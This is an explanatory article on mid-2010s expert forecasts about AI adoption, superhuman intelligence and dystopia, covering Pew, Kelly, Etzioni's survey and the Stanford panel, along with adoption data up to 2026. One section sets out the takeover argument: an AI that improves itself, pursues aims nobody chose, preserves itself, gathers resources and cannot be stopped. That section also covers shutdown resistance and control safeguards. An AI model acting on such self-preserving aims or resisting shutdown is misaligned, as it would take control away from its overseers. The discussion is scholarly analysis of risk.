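# Forecasts that AI will become everyday technology without surpassing human intelligence, and the case against AI dystopia

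## Everyday use, superhuman intelligence and dystopia as three separate claims

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to make computers do work that would otherwise need human thought. Since the mid-2010s, many technologists and researchers have forecast that AI would become part of ordinary life within about ten years without surpassing human intelligence or endangering humanity. Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of *Wired*, made one such forecast in the magazine in 2014. In a passage quoted on Irving Wladawsky-Berger's blog, Kelly described AI as "cheap, reliable, industrial-grade digital smartness running behind everything", a utility that people would notice only when it failed. He contrasted this with HAL 9000, the computer that kills astronauts in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

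That picture contains three claims: AI will become everyday technology within ten years, it will not surpass human intelligence in that time, and it will not bring dystopia. The evidence for each is of a different kind, so being right about everyday use does not show that the forecaster is right about the other two. Surveys can measure use and tests can measure ability, if imperfectly, but whether AI leads to ruin is still mostly a matter of argument.

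### The terms

An everyday technology is one that most people and organisations in a country use routinely, knowingly or not. Someone who has never opened a chatbot may still rely on a spam filter, and Kelly expected AI to be an almost invisible utility. A general-purpose technology is one that most parts of the economy use. Electricity and the internet are both everyday and general-purpose technologies, while television was only an everyday one. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor place AI alongside electricity and the internet. Their "normal technology" view is that AI is a powerful tool whose effects unfold over decades and which people can keep under control.

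A narrow AI system is built for one kind of task. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) gives the example of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, and grades it on a scale based on the share of people a system outperforms: "competent" is above 50%, "expert" above 90%, "virtuoso" above 99%, and "superhuman" above everyone. AlphaGo is superhuman at Go but less than competent at everything else. The claim that AI will not surpass human intelligence must therefore be about a broad range of tasks. If it were about any single task, it would already have been false in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov.

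Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, though definitions differ. OpenAI defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes this definition alongside press reports of an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, under which AGI would be a system able to generate at least $100 billion in profits. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) instead require an AI to match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They reject economic definitions because narrow technologies such as the iPhone also earn billions. Profit is also a poor test here because it makes adoption part of the definition of ability, so everyday use and human-level intelligence are no longer separate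 claims.

Superintelligence is a much higher bar than AGI. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) defined it as "an intellect that is much smarter than the best human brains in practically every ...", including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. This definition excludes companies and the scientific community. They can do things no individual can, but they are not intellects, and they are worse than a single person at many tasks, such as holding a conversation. The gap between AGI and superintelligence is wide. A system could match an educated adult in every other field and beat every specialist in mathematics, and whether it had "surpassed human intelligence" would depend on which standard the forecaster used.

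AI dystopia means a future in which AI causes human extinction, lasting loss of human control, or comparable ruin. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes loss of control as a scenario in which general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. That description is fairly settled, but there is less agreement on whether loss of control should count as ruin. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) distinguish extinction, near-extinction, a loss of autonomy in which people can no longer make meaningful choices, and a loss of control in which AI systems hold political power but leave people considerable freedom in private life. They do not count loss of control alone as an existential risk. Dystopia as defined here includes lasting loss of control, so the probability of dystopia is not interchangeable with the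 probability of existential risk in their sense.

### How the claims come apart

Each of the three claims can be true or false, which gives eight possible combinations. Kelly's view is one of them, and three others are enough to show that the truth of one claim does not determine whether the others are true.

First, a world full of narrow AI could still suffer great harm from it. Social media feeds are a mild, existing example. Many people use their recommendation algorithms, a kind of AI, every day, and critics have blamed them for many social ills. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss this example but note that research on those harms remains inconclusive, so it is not proof of catastrophe. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) describes how such damage might become catastrophic. Under its "accumulative" hypothesis, security weaknesses and the erosion of economic and political structures build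 up until a triggering event causes irreversible collapse, without superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such risks would be existential. Catastrophe could also come faster. Hendrycks and colleagues list an AI able to engineer and produce a pandemic pathogen among the types that could arrive before AGI.

Superhuman AI that stays under control is just as coherent. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) sorts futures with extremely powerful AI by whether the AI is aligned with human interests and whether people keep control of it. Only the combination of misalignment and lost control is catastrophic. When the AI is aligned and controlled, people have an extremely powerful system that promotes human flourishing. One can imagine a system that outthinks every living scientist but works only on the questions it is given and runs on machines its operators can switch off. The classification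 shows that this involves no contradiction, but gives no reason to expect it. It also doesn't specify who controls the AI, and an obedient superintelligence controlled by a tyrant might still be ruinous.

A superintelligence could also be running in a developer's data centre while the public still uses only the modest, specialised tools that Kelly describes. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports the view that deployment should not be a criterion of AGI, because legal, ethical and safety constraints may keep a capable system out of use. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise say that their measure of ability does not directly predict automation or the spread of AI through the economy.

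The three claims are logically independent, but they may still be statistically dependent. Suppose a forecaster gives each claim a probability of 80%. If the claims were statistically independent, the probability that all three are true would be about 51%. If they were not, it could be anywhere from 40% to 80%. Most people who fear catastrophe think superhuman AI is the most likely cause, so for them, evidence that AI will stay below human level is also evidence against dystopia. The two claims remain distinct because narrow AI could also cause harm.

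### What makes a forecast checkable

A forecast needs a date, because otherwise it can always come true later. It also needs a threshold and an agreed way of deciding whether it has been reached, or both sides can claim to have been right on the same facts.

Kelly's prose mostly lacks these, but one sentence comes close. He wrote that in the next ten years, 99% of the AI that people interact with, directly or indirectly, would be "supersmart specialists". History of Information, an online chronology, dates the article to 27 October 2014, so the period ended in October 2024. Kelly did not say how to measure that share. A general-purpose chatbot is only one of the many AI systems a person meets in a week, but it may account for much of the time that person spends with AI.

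"Everyday use" has the same difficulty. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study that found 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, and that this use made up between 0.5% and 3.5% of work hours. On this data, a forecast of everyday use would have been right if it set the threshold at a third of adults, but wrong if it set it at a tenth of working time.

The claim about superhuman intelligence is hard to test. Bostrom's 1998 paper made the case for superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century, or by about 2033, but his demanding definition includes general wisdom, for which there is no accepted test. Hendrycks and colleagues offer a procedure for the lower bar of AGI. They take ten broad abilities from a standard psychological model of human cognition, weight each at 10%, and adapt the tests that psychologists give to people, so that a total of 100% means AGI. OpenAI's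 GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27% and its GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%; the paper covers no later model. GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, and nothing for storing new long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total can mislead, because a system that scored 90% with no long-term memory would still have a form of amnesia. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) applies this to claims that AGI has arrived. If the standard is matching a well-educated adult across all ten abilities, the systems tested in 2025 fail it, however high their best scores, though they might meet a definition based on economic value.

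Making a forecast question precise can make its answer less informative. The forecasting platform Metaculus ran a question on "human-machine intelligence parity" and settled it by performance on exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. Forecasters gave a 95% chance of parity by 2040. Anyone can check the result, but Narayanan and Kapoor consider the question so watered down that the answer reveals little about AI's effects. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) similarly finds that existing tests do not cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with human performance.

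The claim that AI will not bring dystopia is the hardest of the three to score. It could be proved false at any time, but it can be confirmed only when the forecast period ends, and if AI causes human extinction, nobody will be left to score it. A decade without disaster is also weak evidence for the claim. Someone who put the chance of ruin within ten years at 10% gave a 90% chance to a safe decade, so a safe decade multiplies the odds of that view relative to a zero-risk view by only 0.9. A safe decade can refute confident predictions of disaster within that period, but it does little to settle whether there was a smaller risk.

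### The case that sceptics answer

In this debate, a sceptic is someone who doubts that superhuman AI is imminent or that AI will cause a catastrophe. Most of these sceptics think AI is useful. The case they dispute predates current AI. *TASRA* (2023) traces it to warnings by the computing pioneers Alan Turing in 1951 and Norbert Wiener in 1960, and by the mathematician I. J. Good in 1966. Wiener worried that "the purpose put into the machine" might not match what people actually want, and Good added the threat of machines that improve themselves.

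The dystopian scenario has four steps. First, AI reaches human level across most cognitive work. Second, it does the research that produces better AI, which does that research better still, until it is far beyond human ability. Bostrom (2009), in *Superintelligence*, described a version of this recursive self-improvement that takes weeks or even hours. Third, the system has aims that its makers did not choose, because they specified its goal badly or because training gave it a different one. Almost any aim gives it reason to preserve itself and gather resources. Fourth, people cannot stop it, since it can foresee and outmanoeuvre their attempts. Bostrom called it an open question whether the consequences would be good or bad, and thought the answer might depend on the goals built into the system at the start.

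Sceptics who deny that AI will reach human level argue that larger language models will not by themselves learn to plan, or that "intelligence" is not a single quantity on which a machine could overtake people. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) goes further and denies that human cognition is general in any meaningful way. Cappelen and colleagues, who consider the next few thousand years, reply that technical obstacles such as a shortage of training data may matter more over the next few decades than over that longer period. An obstacle that lasted fifteen years would make a ten-year forecast that AI will stay below human level correct without weakening the long-run case for catastrophe.

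The philosopher David Thorstad disputes the claim about self-improvement, and spoke against the "singularity hypothesis" at MINT Lab's *Workshop on Catastrophic AI Risk*. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect automation to take over AI research gradually, without a single moment at which the process runs away. If they are right, people will have more time to react, which would help a great deal. Some danger would remain, because the argument for it does not require runaway self-improvement. Cappelen and colleagues describe millions of merely human-level AIs in charge of large parts of the economy and of weapons systems, in strategic competition with people.

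The dispute over whether AI will pursue aims nobody chose is partly about what early trials can reveal. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a system which took its orders too literally would fail at small tasks long before anyone trusted it with large ones. But *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives mathematical conditions under which virtually any objective defined by outcomes leads to catastrophe once the agent is capable enough, as a result of the agent's competence. If those conditions hold for real systems, good behaviour in a weak system is little evidence of how a strong one will behave. The main question is whether they do hold, which depends partly on whether developers build agents that pursue outcomes or systems that imitate people.

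The last step, that people could not stop such a system, has drawn two kinds of objection. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that engineers already use many forms of control, such as monitoring, audits, and strict limits on what a system may access. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) examines the leading arguments that an advanced AI would resist being switched off, and questions how far they support fears of an existential catastrophe. Cappelen and colleagues reply that as systems grow more powerful, they need more reliable safeguards, and that safeguards can only become so reliable.

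One popular sceptical argument is that society absorbs new technology slowly. The speed of adoption affects everyday use and how much of the economy AI runs when something goes wrong, but the argument does not directly challenge any of the four steps. A system that improved itself inside a laboratory would not need customers first.

Cappelen and colleagues approach the four-step argument from the other side by asking how humanity survives. They find four main ways: the science proves too hard, humanity bans the research, powerful AI has harmless goals, or people reliably detect and disable the systems with harmful ones. Any one of these would prevent catastrophe, so the probability of catastrophe is the chance that the first fails, times the chance that the second fails given that the first has, and so on. If each has a 30% chance of failure, the risk is about 0.8%; at 50% each it is about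 6%, and at 70% it is 24%. To dismiss the danger, a sceptic needs either great confidence in one of the four or moderate confidence in all of them, including confidence that the later ones would work in a world where the earlier ones had already failed.

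## What experts forecast between 2014 and 2016

Few forecasters in the mid-2010s claimed that AI would become everyday technology, that it would not surpass human intelligence, and that it would not lead to dystopia, and also put a date on each claim. The largest group answered questions about jobs and daily life that did not require them to say whether AI would surpass people. A smaller group of senior researchers gave dates for superintelligence, but nobody asked them whether it would be dangerous. A Stanford University panel came closest to making all three claims in 2016, when it looked ahead to 2030.

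### Daily life and jobs by 2025

Between November 2013 and January 2014, the American pollster Pew Research Center and Elon University invited technologists, academics and interested members of the public to answer eight questions about the future of the internet. The question about AI and robotics drew answers from 1,896 people. *AI, Robotics, and the Future of Jobs* (Pew Research Center, 2014) reported that the "vast majority" expected AI and robotics to "permeate wide segments of daily life by 2025". Respondents expected large effects on health care, transport, customer service and home maintenance.

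This forecast has a date but no threshold for how much AI would fulfil it. Respondents answered a bonus question in their own words about how far AI and robotics would be "parts of the ordinary landscape" by 2025. Pew's staff summarised the replies without giving a percentage for "vast majority". A respondent who expected better phone menus and one who expected robot taxis could both count as foreseeing AI in daily life.

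Respondents were also asked whether AI applications and robotic devices would "have displaced more jobs than they have created by 2025", and 48% said yes while 52% said no. They disagreed mostly about economics, since both camps expected machines to take over much existing work. Vint Cerf of Google, one of the optimists, argued that technology had historically created more jobs than it destroyed, because somebody has to make and service the new devices. Tom Standage of *The Economist* countered that earlier revolutions had been slower, which gave people longer to retrain, and had moved them from one kind of unskilled work to another. AI, he argued, threatened skilled workers such as legal clerks. A few of the optimists doubted the technology itself. David Clark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology thought that autonomous devices would still not be truly autonomous twelve years later,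 and Jari Arkko, who chaired the body that sets internet standards, expected some of them to take a long time to deploy at scale.

Pew called the exercise a canvassing because it was not a representative survey, which draws people at random from a defined population so that their answers estimate the whole population's views within a known margin of error. Pew and Elon sent invitations to more than 12,000 people they found through earlier rounds of the study, mailing lists for internet researchers and Pew's own mailing list. Fewer than 16% of them answered the question about AI. People who find AI thrilling or alarming are probably more willing to write a paragraph about it than people who expect little to happen, which would inflate the share who foresaw great change. Most respondents were also not AI specialists. Asked for their primary area of interest in the internet, 19% called themselves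 research scientists, 8% technology developers or administrators, and a third chose "other". About 84% were based in North America.

The 1,896 people who replied were not a random sample of experts, so Pew Research Center presented the numbers as a description of that group only. No margin of error applies, and "experts were evenly divided" over jobs is a statement about these respondents. Even if they had been a random sample, the margin of error would have been about 2.3 percentage points either way, too wide to tell which side had the majority among experts.

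The detailed predictions need even more caution, because each is one person's remark that Pew's staff chose to quote. The table pairs some of the bolder predictions with more guarded answers from the same canvassing.

| Part of life | A bold forecast for 2025 | A more guarded answer |
|---|---|---|
| Cars | Self-driving cars are very likely (Vint Cerf, Google) | 2025 is probably too early for large numbers, except in a few isolated places (Doc Searls, Harvard) |
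| Search and digital assistants | Searching Google becomes a dialogue (Cerf); people mostly talk to their devices, which know their history (Hal Varian, Google) | Phone menus and online applications improve, but nothing dramatic happens (a business school professor) |
| Customer service | Online, people often cannot tell whether they are chatting with a person or a program, and many have stopped caring (Judith Donath, Harvard) | Most commercial services need a "human please" option (a self-employed writer) |
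| Office work | AI tools replace routine legal work, accounting and administration (Per Ola Kristensson, St Andrews) | People still handle errors better, if only because others can sue or fire them (Brian Butler, Maryland) |
| Medicine | AI reads X-rays, and people step in only when the machines disagree (Stowe Boyd, GigaOM Research) | Automated health advice adds to consultations with live staff without replacing them (Gary Kreps, George Mason) |
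| The home | Chores effectively stop taking up time, from driving to grocery shopping (Nilofer Merchant, author) | Change is gradual, with no sudden takeover of household tasks (a former chair of an internet standards group) |

Marc Prensky, who ran an education foundation, came closest to giving a threshold for everyday use. He expected AI and robotics to reach close to 100% penetration in many areas, and compared this to mobile phones, which he said more than two-thirds of the world already used daily. Christopher Wilkinson, a retired European Union official, expected AI to leave the vast majority of people untouched for the foreseeable future and to be a niche with a few leading applications, such as banking.

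Some of this disagreement may come from the word "AI". Clark pointed out that AI was already in everyday use in 2014, in speech recognition on phones and face recognition in cameras, and that people stop calling a technique AI once it works. Many respondents also expected the technology to become invisible, and Elizabeth Albrycht of the Paris School of Business thought this would happen as it blended into its surroundings. If they were right, people asked whether they use AI would underreport their use.

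None of the prompts about AI mentioned superhuman intelligence or human extinction, though a few people touched on superhuman intelligence unasked. Jamais Cascio, a futurist, predicted that robots and AI would be background noise in richer countries by 2025, though probably not as "true" self-aware machines. The programmer Seth Finkelstein thought the humanoid robots of films were still a very long way off. These are individual opinions, and the canvassing as a whole is decent evidence only that well-informed people expected AI in everyday use. It is almost no evidence of what they expected about superhuman intelligence or human extinction.

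### Kelly's specialists

Kelly's article for *Wired* appeared two months after Pew's report and explained why AI would spread now, after decades of disappointment. History of Information lists the three causes he named: cheap parallel computation, big data and better algorithms. All three helped neural networks, which are programs that learn by adjusting the connections among many simple units. This learning takes an enormous number of small calculations at the same time, which graphics chips, originally developed for video games, can do cheaply. The internet supplied the examples to learn from, and researchers had found better ways of training networks with many layers. Kelly gave the same explanation in his 2016 book *The Inevitable*, from which the website StartupNation published an excerpt as *Wired Magazine Co-Founder Talks Major Artificial Intelligence Breakthroughs* (2016).

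His most specific forecast was that by 2024 Google's main product would be AI rather than search. He reasoned that Google was using its search engine to improve its AI, since every query and click gave the system more to learn from. The date is clear, but "main product" could mean the one that earns the most, has the most users or takes the most engineering work, and these could be different products. A search engine that answers in sentences written by an AI model would also be hard to classify as either search or AI.

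Kelly expected 99% of AI to consist of specialists, but the three causes, more computing power, more data and better algorithms, could just as well produce a general system. His preference for specialists had more to do with what he thought people would want. In *How to Use Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post about the article, he suggested the name "artificial smartness" because "we don't want it conscious". This forecast about demand would be wrong if customers liked general systems, or if a general system were cheaper to build than a thousand separate ones. Either could happen without a conscious machine.

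In the same post, Kelly also forecast that AI would be a cloud service from which people bought as much intelligence as they needed, and that there would be only two or three major providers. He expected network effects to keep the number small, because a service that improves with use attracts more users, who improve it further, until rivals cannot catch up. Kelly gave no date for this and did not define "major", though the number of providers is easier to check than most of what he wrote.

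Kelly's forecast of modest machines did not reassure everyone. A *New York Times* columnist, in a piece that the Indian newspaper Business Standard carried as *Our machine masters* (2014), worried that people who all followed recommendations based on the behaviour of crowds would begin to make similar choices. This worry concerned narrow AI working as its makers intended, rather than a machine like HAL 9000.

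### Etzioni's survey of when superintelligence would arrive

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought the fear of much more powerful machines to a wide public. He and Müller had also surveyed experts, who expected AI to reach superintelligence within 30 years of reaching a high level of ability and put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome for humanity at about one in three (Müller and Bostrom, 2016, *Future progress in artificial intelligence*). Oren Etzioni, who then headed the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, thought that news coverage exaggerated the danger and that Bostrom relied too much on such surveys, so he decided to run his own.

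According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the AAAI, the main American learned society for AI, sent an anonymous survey to 193 of its fellows on Etzioni's behalf in March 2016. Fellows are researchers honoured for long and significant contributions to AI. The survey's only question quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Eighty fellows (41%) replied.

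| Answer | Share | Number of fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years (by March 2026) | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10 to 25 years (by March 2041) | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni published the results in *MIT Technology Review* that September, with the headline claim that experts did not consider superintelligent AI a threat to humanity. He treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon, and by that definition 92.5% of the fellows thought superintelligence was beyond the horizon or would never arrive.

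The political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine. As Dafoe and Russell, in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, pointed out, Etzioni had not asked anyone about a threat. His only question was about timing. Müller and Bostrom had asked about consequences, and more than half of the respondents from their group of the 100 most-cited AI researchers gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be "on balance bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity. (That figure combines two very different outcomes, so it does not show how many of them feared extinction.)

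Dafoe and Russell's other main objection was that "more than 25 years" does not mean "no risk". Russell had chosen that answer himself and was still one of the best-known people warning about AI. Bostrom, too, thought the experts in his surveys gave too little weight to late dates, and had written that his argument did not depend on an imminent breakthrough. Dafoe and Russell compared Etzioni's inference to ignoring climate change because the worst of it is decades away. They also cited physicists' early dismissal of atomic energy as a warning against declaring that a technology will never come.

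People worried about AI had held this combination of views for some time. *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence*, a 2014 World Economic Forum article, predicted that human-level AI would arrive later than most AI scientists expected. It argued that safety research should start early because the research would take several decades.

Etzioni responded on 2 November 2016. He apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, and welcomed what he saw as agreement that claims about AI risk should rest on data and that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He wrote that "time will tell" about the remaining differences. He did not address the objection that his survey had never asked about danger, which seems hard to rebut.

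The survey does support the narrower claim that senior AI researchers in 2016 did not expect superintelligence soon. Dafoe and Russell accepted this, and argued that the results were consistent with Müller and Bostrom's. The Future of Humanity Institute, which was Bostrom's research centre at Oxford and had Dafoe as an affiliate, noted that their longer comparison of the two surveys found similar results.

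Even the narrower claim has limits. Each fellow picked one period, so the survey recorded best guesses rather than probabilities. A fellow who saw a 20% chance of superintelligence by 2026 would still have chosen a later period, so the zero in the first row does not mean that the fellows thought it impossible by then. The longest period has no end, so it groups a fellow who expected superintelligence in 2045 with one who expected it in 2500. Because Bostrom's definition sets a high bar, the answers also do not show when the fellows expected AI merely to match people.

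### The Stanford panel's reasons for seeing no imminent threat

Etzioni was also on a seventeen-member panel that studied how AI would affect a typical North American city by 2030. The panel began work in the autumn of 2015, before his survey, and included the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who later published his own predictions with dates attached. It was part of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, a Stanford project that plans to assess AI every five years for at least a century. The project's first report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), came out in the same month as Etzioni's article. The survey and the report were separate exercises, but because Etzioni was involved in both, they are not wholly independent evidence of expert opinion.

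The panel wrote that it had found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind", partly because nobody had built a machine with lasting long-term goals and intentions of its own, and nobody was likely to in the near future. The panel also stressed that AI was specialised. Each application took years of focused research and had to be built for its particular task, and no "general purpose" AI existed.

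These reasons address different steps of the argument for catastrophe. AI that stays specialised never reaches human level across most cognitive work, and even a very capable system has no aims of its own to pursue against people if it lacks long-term goals. But both reasons describe how engineers built AI in 2016, and they support a forecast for 2030 only if engineers keep building it in much the same way. If someone found a way to train one system to do many tasks, the point about specialisation would fail. The point about goals would become weaker, because a system that can do many things is worth more to its owner if it can also carry out a long project without supervision.

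In its overview the panel went further and wrote that a race of superhuman robots was not on the horizon "or probably even possible". This claim is much bolder than the one about imminent threats because it has no time limit, and observations about the AI of one decade cannot support it.

The reassurance also covered only machines that choose to do harm by themselves. The panel accepted that people could use AI for harmful purposes. It left military applications out of its study because the focus was on city life, but said they deserved careful monitoring. Its reassurance therefore did not rule out an AI-assisted war.

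The panel's boldest forecasts about everyday life concerned transport. It expected self-driving vehicles to be commonplace soon. By 2030 city-dwellers would own fewer cars and live further from work, and traffic jams and parking problems would disappear. The panel was more cautious about robots, which it expected to deliver packages and clean offices, but the cost of reliable machinery would limit them to narrow commercial uses for the foreseeable future. It expected the police to rely heavily on AI by 2030 for surveillance, fraud detection and predicting crime. In most workplaces AI would replace tasks before whole jobs, though taxi and truck driving were among the exceptions.

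The panel attached conditions to its forecasts for medicine and education. AI could improve the health of millions of people if doctors and patients came to trust it, and its use in teaching would grow significantly if schools could combine it with face-to-face lessons. These conditions make the forecasts more honest but harder to prove wrong. If AI had little effect on hospitals by 2030, the panel could fairly reply that doctors and patients had not trusted it.

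Barbara Grosz, who had chaired the committee overseeing the panel, and Peter Stone, who had chaired the panel, recalled in *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence* (2018) that both groups also wanted the report to start conversations about how society might shape AI and share its benefits. The panel had warned that a fearful society would slow AI down or drive it underground, and so hinder the work of making it safe. Its members were therefore partly trying to calm the public. That doesn't make their judgement wrong, but it is a reason to look more closely at their arguments than at their tone. The committee hoped that later readers would learn from both the failures and the successes of the predictions.

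### Overpopulation on Mars

The best-known sceptical remark of the period came from Andrew Ng, who had taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google before becoming chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, an interview from February 2015, he compared trying to prevent AI from turning evil with trying to prevent overpopulation on Mars. He said both might be pressing problems in hundreds of years, but he couldn't usefully work on either yet. A year later, according to Higginbotham's (2016) *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, he told a conference, "Worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars."

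Ng had a technical reason for thinking the problem was remote. Systems that translated between English and Chinese had processed far more text in both languages than anyone could read in a lifetime, but they translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He inferred that people learn very differently, and that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. This was sound evidence of how efficiently machines learned in 2015, but weaker evidence of what they could eventually do, because an inefficient learner with enough data and computing power may still become a good translator. Ng's only estimate was "maybe hundreds of years from now, maybe thousands", and he added that he did not know.

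Ng's comparison also contains a claim about what work is worthwhile, and his opponents disagreed with him most directly on this point. If making advanced AI safe takes several decades of research, as the two writers for the World Economic Forum believed, then work on a problem several decades away should start immediately. Ng replied in effect that nobody knew how to start. He also saw no path by which software would "turn evil", and he doubted that the field was on the way to consciousness. But the danger described by his more careful opponents, such as Dafoe and Russell, requires neither. It comes from giving a very capable system an objective that its makers specified badly.

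Like many of Pew's respondents, Ng was more worried about jobs. He thought smarter machines might displace workers in all kinds of fields much faster than industrialisation had displaced farm workers.

Ten years later, the AI researcher Toby Walsh revisited the remark in *Will artificial intelligence outsmart humankind?* (2025). He granted that Ng had a point in 2015, when AI was "stuck in the laboratory" and far from affecting most people's lives, but thought this was no longer true. He cited Tesla's self-driving taxis in Austin, Texas, and unprecedented investment in AI. He thought it reasonable to suppose that AI would match and probably exceed human intelligence within the lifetime of today's children.

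Walsh somewhat overstated how remote AI had been. Clark had found it in phones and cameras before 2015, and the Stanford panel wrote in 2016 that it already pervaded people's lives. Walsh's evidence is also more about everyday use and the pace of development than about danger. It undermines Ng's claim that the matter was centuries away, but it does not show that a capable AI would do harm, and Walsh does not worry much about AGI. He thinks the risk comes more from power than from intelligence, because an AGI would have to exist within present power structures and one person's AGI would compete with everyone else's.

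## Whether AI became everyday technology

Pew's respondents expected AI and robotics to permeate daily life by 2025, but they set no threshold. Whether they were right about AI depends on whether one measures contact with AI inside other products, deliberate use by individuals, use by firms, or depth of use. The forecast is easier to judge for robots, because most of the ones people expected have not arrived.

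### Contact with AI inside other products

Contact with AI is the broadest measure and the hardest to survey, because people can't report contact they don't notice. The forecast was almost certainly right by this measure, but it was also easy to fulfill, because phones and cameras already used AI in 2014, as David Clark pointed out that year.

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks a large sample of American businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. In mid-October 2026, 65.8% said no and 9.6% did not know, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*. The question gave machine learning as an example of AI, and spam filters rely on machine learning, so many of the firms that said no were probably using AI in that sense without noticing.

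On 19 October the Bureau began using the term "Super Intelligence", after an executive order in September told federal agencies to write it instead of "artificial intelligence". The software developer Simon Willison (2026) noted the change in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*. The official name is unrelated to Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. In the next round, 13.9% of businesses did not know whether they used the technology, while the share answering yes hardly moved, from 24.6% to 24.2%. IBTimes UK cautions that the data do not show that the new name caused the rise in businesses that did not know.

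Kelly expected AI to be a utility running behind everything, but people mostly report using AI as a product they open on purpose. In August 2026 Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 small-business owners who were graduates of its training programme (The Tribune, *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc*, 2026). Among the owners who used AI, 86% used standalone chatbots such as ChatGPT and 54% used AI features inside software they already had, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses*. This is weak evidence, because the programme's graduates are not typical owners and may have overlooked some built-in features.

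### Deliberate use by individuals

OpenAI said in December 2026 that ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying customers, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in November 2023 and 800 million in October 2025, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026).

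These are weekly active users, meaning people rather than searches, as The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* explains. Someone who asks one question a week counts as much as someone who uses ChatGPT all day. OpenAI produces the count, which excludes people who use only rival products.

Even so, 1.2 billion is only about one person in seven worldwide. If only chatbots count, Marc Prensky's forecast of almost complete penetration in many areas was far too bold. Christopher Wilkinson's forecast that AI would leave most people untouched looks better by this measure than one might expect, but a product with more than a billion weekly users is not the niche he described.

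The Real-Time Population Survey questions individuals across the United States, so it does not depend on a company's own count. It put the use of generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) for work at about 41% in November 2025, according to the San Francisco Fed's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*. At the 2025 deadline, a large minority of Americans used it at work. The figure leaves out people who used it only at home.

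### Use by firms

The share of firms that told the Census Bureau they used AI rose from about 10% to 17% in November 2025 because the Bureau changed its question, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026). The old question asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services". The new one asked about "any of its business functions", which also includes marketing, accounts and office administration.

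Growth since then is real, because the question stayed the same until the change of name. The share was between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), and 24.6% by October. Firms' plans have predicted their use of AI fairly well. A Federal Reserve note (2026) found that about 9% of firms planned at the start of 2025 to use AI within six months, and that the actual rate was in line with this by the end of June.

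The St. Louis Fed economists also tried to explain why only 5% to 7% of firms had earlier reported using AI, when some 35% to 40% of American workers were using it on the job. They attributed the gap to the survey question, which covered only use in production, and tested this against Europe, where statisticians show firms a list of eight AI technologies and ask about use for any purpose. On average, European firms are five times as likely to use AI for any purpose as for production. If the same ratio held in the United States, the 7% of early 2025 would have meant about 34% for any purpose. But when the Census Bureau broadened its question, only half that share reported using AI. The economists suggest that a list of technologies reminds firms of uses that one general question misses, and two Census supplements with longer lists did find higher rates. The wording clearly matters a great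 deal, but nobody has shown that it accounts for the whole gap.

Another complication is that most firms are small, so *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census working paper, also weights each firm by its number of employees. Other researchers survey senior executives. For *Firm Data on AI*, for example, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 of them in four countries. The figures below date from November 2025 to March 2026.

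| Whom the figure describes | What counts as use | Share |
|---|---|---|
| US firms, each counted once (*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026)) | AI in a business function | 18% |
| US firms, weighted by employees (*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*) | AI in a business function | 32% |
| Firms in the US, UK, Germany and Australia (Yotzov and colleagues) | The firm actively uses AI | 69% |
| The US labour force (San Francisco Fed) | The person works at a firm that has adopted AI | 78% |

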